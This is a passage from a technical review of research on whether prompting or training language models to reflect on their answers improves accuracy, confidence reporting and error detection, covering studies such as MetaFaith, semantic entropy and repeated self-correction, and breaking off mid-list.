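Several studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues found that models trained to reason often criticise and revise their work without being asked. A review prompt may then duplicate what the model already does. The Qwen results are consistent with this. Brown's cycle scored at most one point higher than chain-of-thought on five tasks and almost six points lower on the other.

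The results for Qwen and Llama do not establish that the review prompt duplicates the reasoning trace, because the two models differ in much more than reasoning training. A better experiment would test one model with its reasoning trace on and off, each with and without the review prompt. If the prompt duplicates the trace, it should help less when the trace is on. *Think²* left Qwen's trace on throughout.

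Model size may also matter. Liu and colleagues describe work by Advani suggesting that metacognitive prompts can harm reasoning models below roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The small models found and corrected some errors but introduced new ones in the process. Both models in *Think²* are close to that threshold, and their results are weak evidence about the far larger reasoning models that companies now deploy.

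More reflection does not always help, even when a model reflects unprompted. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, Xiang and colleagues monitored signs of reflection during a model's reasoning and ended the reasoning once it seemed sufficient. This shortened the reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy.

### What a gain in accuracy can show

If a review prompt raises accuracy in a fair comparison, the prompt caused that model to give more correct answers on that kind of task. The result would also be evidence that the review itself helped if the control prompt were equally long and gave equally good hints, but none of these studies had such a control.

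These tests score only the final answer, so even an accuracy gain in a perfectly controlled test would not show whether the written reflection describes the model's actual computation. A model can answer correctly and still invent its account of how it reached the answer.

The reflection may well influence the answer, since the model reads its own earlier text as it writes. But the reflection can improve the answer without reporting what went on inside the model beforehand. For example, a model that writes "let me check the second sentence again" may do better because those words lead it to repeat the sentence, whatever process produced them.

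Bai and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning sometimes didn't match its final answer, and acknowledged that the reasoning may not show how the model reached that answer. They also had people rate 300 explanations from GPT-3.5. The raters judged at least 80% on each dataset to be highly relevant to the question, and at least 84% to contain enough information for a reader to work out the answer. These ratings measure how useful an explanation is to a reader, so an invented explanation could score just as highly.

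## Tests of confidence: what the model says, what it computes and what is correct

Many review prompts end by asking the model to rate its confidence. That rating can match the model's internal confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers, with 90% confidence, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The capital is Canberra, but if the model also answers Sydney in 18 of 20 fresh attempts, its stated confidence matches its internal confidence.

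Correctness and stated confidence are fairly easy to record. Internal uncertainty is harder because researchers can estimate it in several ways, such as from the agreement between repeated answers, token probabilities, or activations. These estimates can disagree, so researchers who claim that a model reports its uncertainty faithfully need to say which one they used.

### How MetaFaith scores a hedge

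In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a model's answers matches its internal confidence, using 19 models and ten datasets. They split each answer into separate claims, and another language model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. "Obama was possibly born in 1961" would get a lower rating than "Obama was born in 1961".

To estimate internal confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and had a language model judge whether each one supported the claim. A contradiction scored 1, an unclear verdict 0.5 and support 0. Internal confidence is 1 minus the average score. If 12 answers support a claim, 4 are unclear and 4 contradict it, the average is 6/20, so the confidence is 0.7.

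For an answer with *N* claims, the faithfulness score is

$$F = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\,\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

where dec is the decisiveness of claim *A*<sub>n</sub> and conf is the model's internal confidence in it. A flat assertion of the claim in the example has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.7. A hedge with a decisiveness of 0.7 scores a perfect 1. The answer key plays no part in the calculation.

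The score for a whole dataset weights every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1 equally, so a large number of easy questions cannot dominate it. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because *F* equals its internal confidence on each claim and the average of all levels is 0.5.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the measure. Suppose a model gives one-claim answers and words them all with a decisiveness of 0.5. Its *F* ranges from 0.5, when its confidence is 0 or 1, to 1, when its confidence is 0.5, and the average is 0.75. Yet readers can't learn anything about the model's uncertainty from the wording, just as they can't from the fixed report of "middle" in the theoretical argument. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore mean that the model's hedges follow its uncertainty, or only that it hedges more often. To tell which, researchers need to check whether decisiveness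 rises with confidence.

### What the metacognitive prompts changed

Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models in the main results had average scores between 0.38 and 0.52. They often sounded almost fully certain even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty helped, though no single wording was best for every model. When Liu and colleagues picked the best request for each dataset, GPT-5's score rose from 0.46 to 0.64.

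Their metacognitive prompts came in three kinds:

- Prompts that encourage the model to write "meta-thoughts", in which it reflects on its confidence as it answers.
- Prompts that describe the model as an agent with high metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that it is good at recognising how certain it is.
- Prompts that combine this description with examples of uncertain language.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 versions of each kind. The researchers put one version in the system instruction, which precedes the user's question, and kept a generic request for uncertainty in the question itself. They used the combination of description and examples for the main results because it worked best in early trials.

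With these prompts, the largest gain in any model's average score was 0.30 over no instruction and 0.24 over the generic request alone. The results hardly varied between versions of the prompt. When the researchers removed the metacognitive framing, the gains were no longer systematic, which suggests that the framing helped beyond making the instruction longer.

Models also declined to answer less often with the metacognitive prompts than with the generic request, at about 2% of the time compared with 7%. Without instruction, they declined about 1% of the time. Accuracy was similar with the metacognitive prompts and the generic request. People preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time, which is evidence that readers find the hedges useful but not that the hedges are faithful.

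Telling a model that it has good access to its own certainty does not give it that access. The instruction may raise scores by making hedged language more likely, perhaps especially where the model already gave competing answers similar probabilities. The average scores cannot show how much of the gain comes from better-placed hedges and how much from more hedging overall.

Other kinds of reflection were less reliable. Asking for an answer and then a revision raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.59 to 0.63 on three sets of factual questions, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.58 to 0.53. A method called FaR, which asks the model to reflect in order to improve its factual calibration, cut GPT-5-Mini's score on one dataset from 0.51 to 0.22. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the reflection producing explanations without more expressions of doubt, which made the answers more decisive.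 FaR also used a different estimate of internal confidence, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

### Reasoning models

The MetaFaith gains have not carried over to models that write long reasoning traces. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) gave such models the combination that had worked best before. Accuracy rose, but average faithfulness stayed about the same on all three estimates of internal confidence.

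Training a model to reason can make it sound less confident without lowering its internal confidence. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces in mathematics and science. The fine-tuned model's output contained much more hesitation, self-questioning and correction. On graduate-level science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while a confidence estimate based on the model's activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89.

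How faithfully a model appears to express its confidence also depends heavily on how that confidence is estimated. Across whole traces, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when Gani and colleagues estimated confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they restarted the model partway through a trace and checked whether it wrote an equivalent next step. Token probabilities depend on the same local wording that determines how decisive a step sounds, which gives the token estimate an advantage. A model may have no single internal uncertainty to report, in which case prompting it for one means asking it to summarize conflicting signals.

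### Faithful to its own uncertainty and still wrong

If a model keeps repeating a mistake it learned in training, its confident wording is still faithful, because it matches the model's internal confidence. In Gani and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 62.8% of competition mathematics problems right but only 6.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its faithfulness, measured with the token-based estimate, was 0.79 on both. On the expert questions, its average decisiveness (0.68) and average internal confidence (0.73) were close to each other but far above its accuracy.

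A model can also be well calibrated without reporting its internal confidence faithfully. If it attaches "60% sure" to every answer and gets 60% of them right, its overall calibration is perfect, although its internal confidence might range from 20% to 100%. In the MetaFaith study, the correlations between faithfulness and two standard measures of factual calibration were below 0.25 in absolute value in most settings, so a prompt that improves one may not improve the other.

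### Training models to report their uncertainty

Training can change a model's reports much more than a prompt does. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model writes a confidence score beside each sentence. Training rewards answers whose confidence scores match the agreement between samples, and also rewards correctness, factual calibration and format.

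The metacognitive feedback adds another judgement. After an answer, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and the training procedure compares this prediction with the actual share:

$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If an answer is more faithful than the average attempt at the same question, the procedure multiplies the faithfulness part of the answer's training signal by 1 + *Z*. Suppose 80% of the answer's scores are faithful. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 80% (*Z* = 1) and 1.64 if it predicted 20% (*Z* = 0.64). Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so the model cannot gain by correctly predicting that it did badly.

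The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. These are the averages for the two 8-billion-parameter models:

| | Llama 3.1, faithfulness | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Qwen3, faithfulness | Qwen3, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| With a MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
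| Reinforcement learning with the feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The trained models gave their confidence as numbers, while the scores in the top two rows are for confidence expressed in words. When a separate language model turned the numbers into phrases such as "probably", the scores were still 0.82 and 0.83.

Llama's scores before training are identical on all ten datasets to its scores with the best ordinary prompts in the MetaFaith study, so these starting scores were probably measured with prompting. Without any instruction, Llama averaged only 0.52 in that study, so its gain over no instruction may be larger than it appears.

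The trained models seem to adjust their hedging to their internal confidence. On the trivia questions, they were about equally faithful when that confidence was low and when it was high, which a fixed hedge could not achieve. Their final scores also exceed the 0.75 that a fixed, middling hedge could score on the original measure. This is weaker evidence, because the study used a revised measure that covers only the range of confidence the model shows, and a fixed hedge can do better on a narrow range.

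Training changes the model's answers as well as its reports of confidence. The gap between stated and internal confidence can therefore shrink because the model describes its uncertainty better, or because its samples come to agree more or less often. Greater faithfulness also did not always make confidence a better predictor of correctness. Adding the metacognitive feedback worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between internal confidence and correctness, from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama but improved it from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen3.

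### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, instead trained a model so that its reports of whether it knew an answer would match whether its answer was correct. They asked the model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, so that it could not judge its answer by reading it.

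Simply counting matches between "yes" and a correct answer would flatter a strong model. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its claims to know matched its correctness 90.7% of the time. It would have scored 92.7% by claiming to know everything. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d'_{\text{type2}}=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

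The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrectly answered questions that it claimed to know. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A model whose claims are unrelated to its correctness scores 0, however often it claims to know the answer. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know 97% of the questions it got right but also 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a score of 0.68.

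The researchers trained a model by adding random noise to its weights to make many variants, testing them, and moving the weights towards the variants that did best. This procedure, called an evolution strategy, let them score behaviour across separate conversations. A variant earned two points for a correct answer it claimed to know, one for a correct answer it claimed not to know, one for a wrong answer it admitted not knowing, and none for a wrong answer it claimed to know. If the score had rewarded only admissions of ignorance, a model could have done well by answering every question wrongly and saying it knew none of the answers.

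Before training, Qwen2.5-3B claimed to know the answers to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the shares were about 71% and 31%, and its score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The scores of the four other models that Park and colleagues trained rose to between 0.89 and 0.94. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 without this training.

A model can do well on this test by learning which topics are familiar, without checking whether the answer is available. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by teaching a model fictional facts before training its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its judgements about the fictional facts also improved, although it had never practised judging them. The improvement also appeared on other datasets and in other languages. This is good evidence for a general skill at predicting success, but a model that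 scores near 1 can still make many errors. The trained Qwen model was wrong on 30% of the questions for which it reported knowing the answer.

### Measures that do not rely on stated confidence alone

A model's stated confidence may poorly reflect information that it could reveal in other ways. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, presents a framework that can use either the confidence a model states or the agreement between several of its answers. The framework also tries to separate self-assessment from ability, since a model can look self-aware on an easy task just by being confident and usually right.

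The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn each test item into a choice between two options, and record the model's answer and confidence.
2. Estimate from the answers how well the model tells the right option from the wrong one.
3. Work out how much of that ability an ideal self-assessor would need to produce the same pattern of confidence in right and wrong answers.
4. Divide the ability needed by the actual ability.

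A score of 0.5 means that an ideal self-assessor with half the model's ability could have produced the same confidence pattern. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, which are now old models. GPT-4 scored 0.36 with a plain request for confidence, 0.56 when the request also asked for several candidate answers, and 0.72 when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two models. How often GPT-4 repeated an answer predicted whether that answer was correct better than its stated confidence did.

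Wang and colleagues argue that their score separates self-assessment from ability, citing how little it changes between tasks. With a plain request for confidence, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight datasets, from mathematics to business ethics. A successful separation would produce such steady scores, but so would a measure that was insensitive to real differences between tasks. The score did vary between models and between ways of obtaining confidence, so it is sensitive to some differences.

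Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) avoids self-reports, an approach inspired by research on animals. In one of its games, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, so it does better if it can tell which questions it would get wrong. Ackerman found growing evidence of this ability in leading models released since early 2024, though it was coarse and depended on context. It is harder for a model to make these choices by imitating how people talk about confidence, but it might still base them on how hard the question seems.

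### Semantic entropy

If agreement between answers predicts correctness, it can also help to detect confabulations about the world. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning. Farquhar and others applied it to detecting hallucinations in a 2024 article in *Nature*, and it has since become a standard method for comparison. A program samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same, for instance by checking whether each answer implies the other. If a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of the answers falls in group *c*, a simple version of the entropy is

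$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

If six of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30 bits. If all ten mean the same city, it is 0. Grouping answers by meaning matters because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings. If all ten answers were worded differently and the program counted each one separately, the entropy would be 3.32 bits whatever they meant.

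High entropy can mean that the model is guessing, but low entropy is harder to interpret. A model asked for Australia's capital scores 0 whether it answers "Sydney" ten times or "Canberra" ten times.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the cases that semantic entropy misses. They took one answer from a model at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the answer a self-consistent error if all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong.

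Among the nine Qwen and Llama models tested, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

The researchers then tested several error detectors. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

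| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus a probe on another model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail here, because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. Every other detector also got worse, including a probe with direct access to activations, and this result is more informative. The signal distinguishing these errors from correct answers is weaker inside the model as well as in its output.

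Asking the model whether its answer is true is a simple review prompt. On self-consistent errors, it scored higher than semantic entropy in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but semantic entropy was better in all eight on errors that varied. A review prompt can therefore help a little when repeated answers all agree, though its scores on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75.

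A different model helps because models tend to make different errors. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave that answer to only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this difference by feeding one model's answer to a second model and training a probe on the second model's activations. The improvement comes from outside evidence, which a model cannot get by examining itself more carefully.

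Agreement between a model's repeated answers can still help detect errors. In some models, most errors vary from one answer to the next, and semantic entropy was the best at detecting these errors among methods that need no training.

### Misleading text in the prompt

A prompt can also turn an uncertain or correct model into a confidently wrong one. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models the same questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that another model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods, sampling 15 answers in each condition. The models answered most questions correctly nearly every time when the passage was correct, but often gave only wrong answers to a question when it was misleading.

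The researchers estimated uncertainty from the scores that a model gives to its *K* most likely next tokens. If these scores are *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>K</sub>, one of their two measures is

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Higher scores count as more evidence and so as lower uncertainty. In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-7B names Joe Biden as the president of the United States, which was correct when the model was trained, and its top token scores about 31. After a sentence stating that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model gives the false name and its top token scores about 45.

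Zhou and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They selected questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with a misleading one. Uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, whereas a useful warning signal would have risen as the answers went wrong.

Two features of the measurement limit what this result means. The published comparison averages the lowest uncertainties in each answer, so it describes the tokens the model was most certain about. EU also differs from the spread of the probabilities, since adding 10 to every token's score lowers EU without changing any of the probabilities.

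Low uncertainty may also be reasonable if it concerns what the passage claims, even when the passage is false. Token scores do not separate this from certainty about the world. A review prompt could have the same problem, because the misleading passage is still in the context when the model reviews its answer.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of detecting wrong answers on three datasets without added passages. Asking the model whether it was right gave AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.78. Probes trained on activations gave the best result in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions that invite false beliefs, the best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.54 for the model's own judgement. The activations evidently contained information about correctness that was missing from the model's own judgement. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples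 and may partly have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

### Reasoning prompts and the signs of error

Review prompts usually make a model write out some reasoning, and reasoning changes the signals that error detectors use. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompts. They did not test review prompts, so their results apply to metacognitive prompting only by analogy.

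On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.8% to 91.6%. The model also became more certain, as the entropy of its probabilities over the answer options fell by more than half. But those probabilities became worse at detecting errors, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.76. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4%, entropy fell by 87%, and AUROC dropped from 0.72 to 0.64. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones without reasoning, but often had nearly the same probabilities with it.

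Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on four datasets, with four models, three reasoning prompts and two ways of marking answers. Detection was worse with the reasoning prompts in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. This is only a modest majority, because random variation would lower about half the scores if reasoning had no effect.

The paper's conclusion that consistency-based detectors are more robust has mixed support. A method that has a model judge its answer against other samples got worse in 68 of 96 set-ups, and two methods that measure agreement between samples more directly got worse in 48 and 56. A score computed from the model's attention, which is an internal signal, got worse in only 41, contrary to the claim that internal signals are affected more.

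The drop in detection also has two possible causes. Reasoning may make the model more confident in an error it would have made anyway, which would make the error harder to detect. Or it may correct the errors that were easy to detect, so that the remaining ones are harder on average. Researchers could separate these explanations by taking only the questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning, and comparing detection between the two conditions. Cheng and colleagues plotted probabilities for the errors that remained after reasoning, but their overall detection scores do not isolate these questions.

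One of their examples does show confidence rising while the answer stays wrong. A model had to name Walter Matthau's first film. With a prompt that breaks a problem into smaller steps, it wrote that its answer relied on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled repeatedly, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in three of 15 answers in one test and one of 20 in another, showing some uncertainty that the model's stated certainty no longer reflected.

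## Tests of repeated self-critique

Repeated self-critique combines two risks. A model can change a right answer to a wrong one when it reviews its work, and it can make the same mistake in many independent attempts. If it revises its answer until the answer stops changing, a reader may take that stability as a sign that the answer is right. Researchers call this process intrinsic self-correction when the model uses only its own knowledge and earlier text, without correction from an answer key, a tool, a person or another model.

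### The role of the answer key

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that some impressive self-correction results had depended on the answer key. Researchers in those studies had used it to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so random guessing among the remaining four, without repeats, would have fixed half the wrong answers in two rounds and raised accuracy to about 88%.

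Without the key, the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. These were their accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics, first answer | After one review | After two | Common sense, first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
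| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model improved after review. Some differences are small, and all the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set. The large losses on common sense probably arose because the wrong options often looked relevant and a request to look for problems biased the model towards another option. Neutral wording did not prevent this in Llama 2, whose prompt told it to assume the answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

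Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look useful. In an earlier study, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a writing task that required certain words. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it.

### What newer models changed

A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that no major work had shown models successfully correcting themselves using their own feedback on general tasks under fair conditions. Newer results are more favourable, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers, and revision improved results on every benchmark when pooled across the models. However, the researchers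 had chosen tasks where they thought revision could help, and they did not compare revision with another use of the same computation, such as a majority vote.

The gains were smallest for the strongest models, Google's Gemini Pro versions, which went from 34.2% to 35.4% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while it reasons. This built-in reflection also has limits. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in the reasoning of eight models with their final answer, and concluded that the first attempt matters. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would seem more useful. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition cites evidence that reasoning models can reinforce their own errors through flawed reflection.

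The effect of repeated self-critique depends on the method. In *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), standard self-correction methods lowered accuracy in most cases, often because small models changed right answers to wrong ones. A method that had the model first describe the task in abstract terms improved accuracy over repeated rounds, mostly in the early ones.

### Evidence that repeated review settles

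Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* that performance improved over rounds of self-correction and then levelled off. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, for text and GPT-4 for tasks with images. In one task, the model continued toxic text and was then given a general instruction in each new round to avoid toxicity, with the earlier conversation still in view. The toxicity of its continuations levelled off after about six rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, performance peaked in the first round and stayed at that level.

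The researchers estimated uncertainty with semantic entropy for free text and with option probabilities for multiple-choice questions. Both estimates generally fell from round to round. The researchers also trained a probe to recognise toxicity and compared its direction with the model's activations, averaged over all layers. The activations moved towards the non-toxic side and then levelled off.

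They propose that the instruction activates a moral concept, which lowers uncertainty and so makes performance settle. As support, they used the change in the probe's readings between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty would rise or fall, and were right 83% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often uncertainty fell, since a program that always predicted a fall might also do well. Their mathematical argument is also flawed. It allows only two concepts, moral and immoral, so their probabilities must add up to 1, but it concludes that the probability of the moral concept is close to 0 and that of the immoral concept is even lower.

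The same team's later version of the work, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that uncertainty kept falling after performance had stopped improving.

In another experiment, Liu, Mao and colleagues used immoral instructions in every round, and the activations settled on the toxic side instead. A single immoral instruction in round 2, 5 or 8 also pushed them sharply toward toxicity, even after several moral ones. This suggests that convergence reflects the instructions and is not in itself a sign of truth. Steering the model this way is useful for removing toxic language, because the user knows the right direction in advance, but a user asking a factual question does not. The researchers left reasoning tasks out of their analysis because whether self-correction works there is disputed.

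### Evidence that it wavers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked models yes-or-no questions of fact and, after each answer, prompted them with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The prompt gave no hint about which answer was correct. In the main test of 3,270 questions, accuracy fell for all nine models. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 69.6% to 49.2%, GPT-4o from 84.1% to 79.2%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 79.7% to 78.1%.

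Llama-3.1-8B reversed 58.8% of its right answers. Its accuracies imply that it also reversed about two-thirds of its wrong ones, so it changed answers largely regardless of whether they were right. GPT-4o was more selective, reversing 11% of its right answers and about 29% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had far more right answers than wrong ones to begin with.

GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times over ten rounds on 81.3% of the questions. Because each question had only two possible answers, it kept returning to answers it had already rejected.

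Zhang and colleagues examined the Llama models with a tuned lens, which translates the activations at each layer into scores for possible output tokens. They compared the scores for the right and wrong answers layer by layer. The leading answer switched with an average frequency of 14.1% during self-correction, compared with 8.3% during the first answer. In Llama-3-8B, the layer-by-layer pattern after "Are you sure?" closely resembled the pattern after "You are wrong", so the model apparently processed a neutral question much like a contradiction.

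Repeating the original question after the review prompt reduced GPT-4o's reversals of right answers from 11.3% to 6.0%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ten or fewer examples of keeping a right answer after the review prompt eliminated these reversals. But this training may teach a model to keep any answer, right or wrong. The published accuracies imply that the fine-tuned GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter of its mistakes, while the fine-tuned Llama corrected only about 2%.

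The experiments ended in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues noticed in a few manual trials that a newer GPT-4o seemed less likely to change its answers, so the amount of wavering in current models may be quite different.

### Steady accuracy with changing answers

The two accounts are compatible, partly because Liu, Mao and colleagues tracked average performance, while Zhang and colleagues counted changes to individual answers. Average performance can stay the same even as individual answers keep changing.

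Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out when this happens. They applied the arithmetic of a single review round after round, assuming that the share *f* of wrong answers fixed and the share *b* of right ones spoiled stay constant. If *a*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy of the first answers, the accuracy after *t* rounds is

$$a_t=a^*+(1-b-f)^t\,(a_0-a^*),\qquad a^*=\frac{f}{f+b}$$

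With *f* at 30% and *b* at 10%, the limit *a*\* is 75%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 60%, then 66%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%, then about 80%. Both approach 75%. At that limit, 750 of every 1,000 answers are right. Each further round makes 75 of those wrong and corrects 75 of the other 250, so accuracy stays the same even though 150 answers change.

Yang and colleagues compared the formula with the results of five rounds of self-correction on eight models and eight datasets, and it fitted closely. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. The models saw only their latest answer, and a model that sees the whole conversation may behave differently. The researchers also used a mild form of review, in which they only asked the question again.

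The formula gives a limit of about 53% for Llama-3.1-8B, based on Zhang and colleagues' figures. The model's accuracy would therefore stabilize, but at a level little better than a coin toss.

### The Mirror Loop

Over repeated rounds of self-critique, a model's wording can settle, as its accuracy can. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) argues that a model that keeps reviewing its own text ends up rephrasing it without getting closer to the truth. DeVilling, an independent researcher, ran 144 sequences of ten rounds each on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all small, older models. The tasks were arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model only criticised and revised its own output, while in the other half it also received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a fact check.

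The main measure was the edit distance between successive drafts, divided by their length. Without an outside check, it fell as follows:

| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55% |

The share of new three-word sequences also fell to almost nothing, as did the change in meaning, estimated by comparing numerical representations of the drafts. On arithmetic and code, where DeVilling could check the answers, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. In the runs with an outside check, the change per round rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

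This is good evidence that these models changed their drafts less and less under these instructions, but much weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim of "a structural limit on self-correction". In the sequences without a check, the model had to improve or correct its answer in every round without adding new information. That instruction favours stagnation, because a model that obeys it can do little except reword after the first few revisions. The models broke the rules in only 23 of 1,440 rounds. DeVilling offers this as reassurance, but it also means that the instruction had its full effect.

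Less change may also mean that the model has found the right answer and has no reason to keep revising it. DeVilling reports that wrong answers persisted while the drafts settled, which would count against this explanation, but the paper gives no accuracy figures by round. Edit distance cannot distinguish between the two cases because it does not measure correctness.

The revisions did not always level off. The paper defines a plateau as an average change below 0.05 over three rounds, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences without a check reached one. Gemini was still changing its drafts by about 17% a round in rounds six and seven.

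The 28% rebound is also hard to interpret because adding a new fact or calculation to the prompt will usually change the next draft, whether or not it makes the draft more accurate. A better experiment would drop the ban on new information, score every draft against an answer key, and include a sham check that adds text of the same length but no evidence. If only the real check raised accuracy, the result would directly support DeVilling's argument.

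### How a loop can settle on an error

Even if *The Mirror Loop* is weak evidence, there is a plausible way for a closed loop to make an error permanent:

1. The model makes a mistake because it has learned something false, for instance that Sydney is the capital of Australia.
2. The mistake enters the prompt as part of the first answer, and the model now reads it along with the question.
3. The model looks for problems, but it judges the answer with the same false belief that produced it, so the answer looks right.
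4. The approval enters the prompt too. In the next round, the model reads an answer and a favourable review of it.
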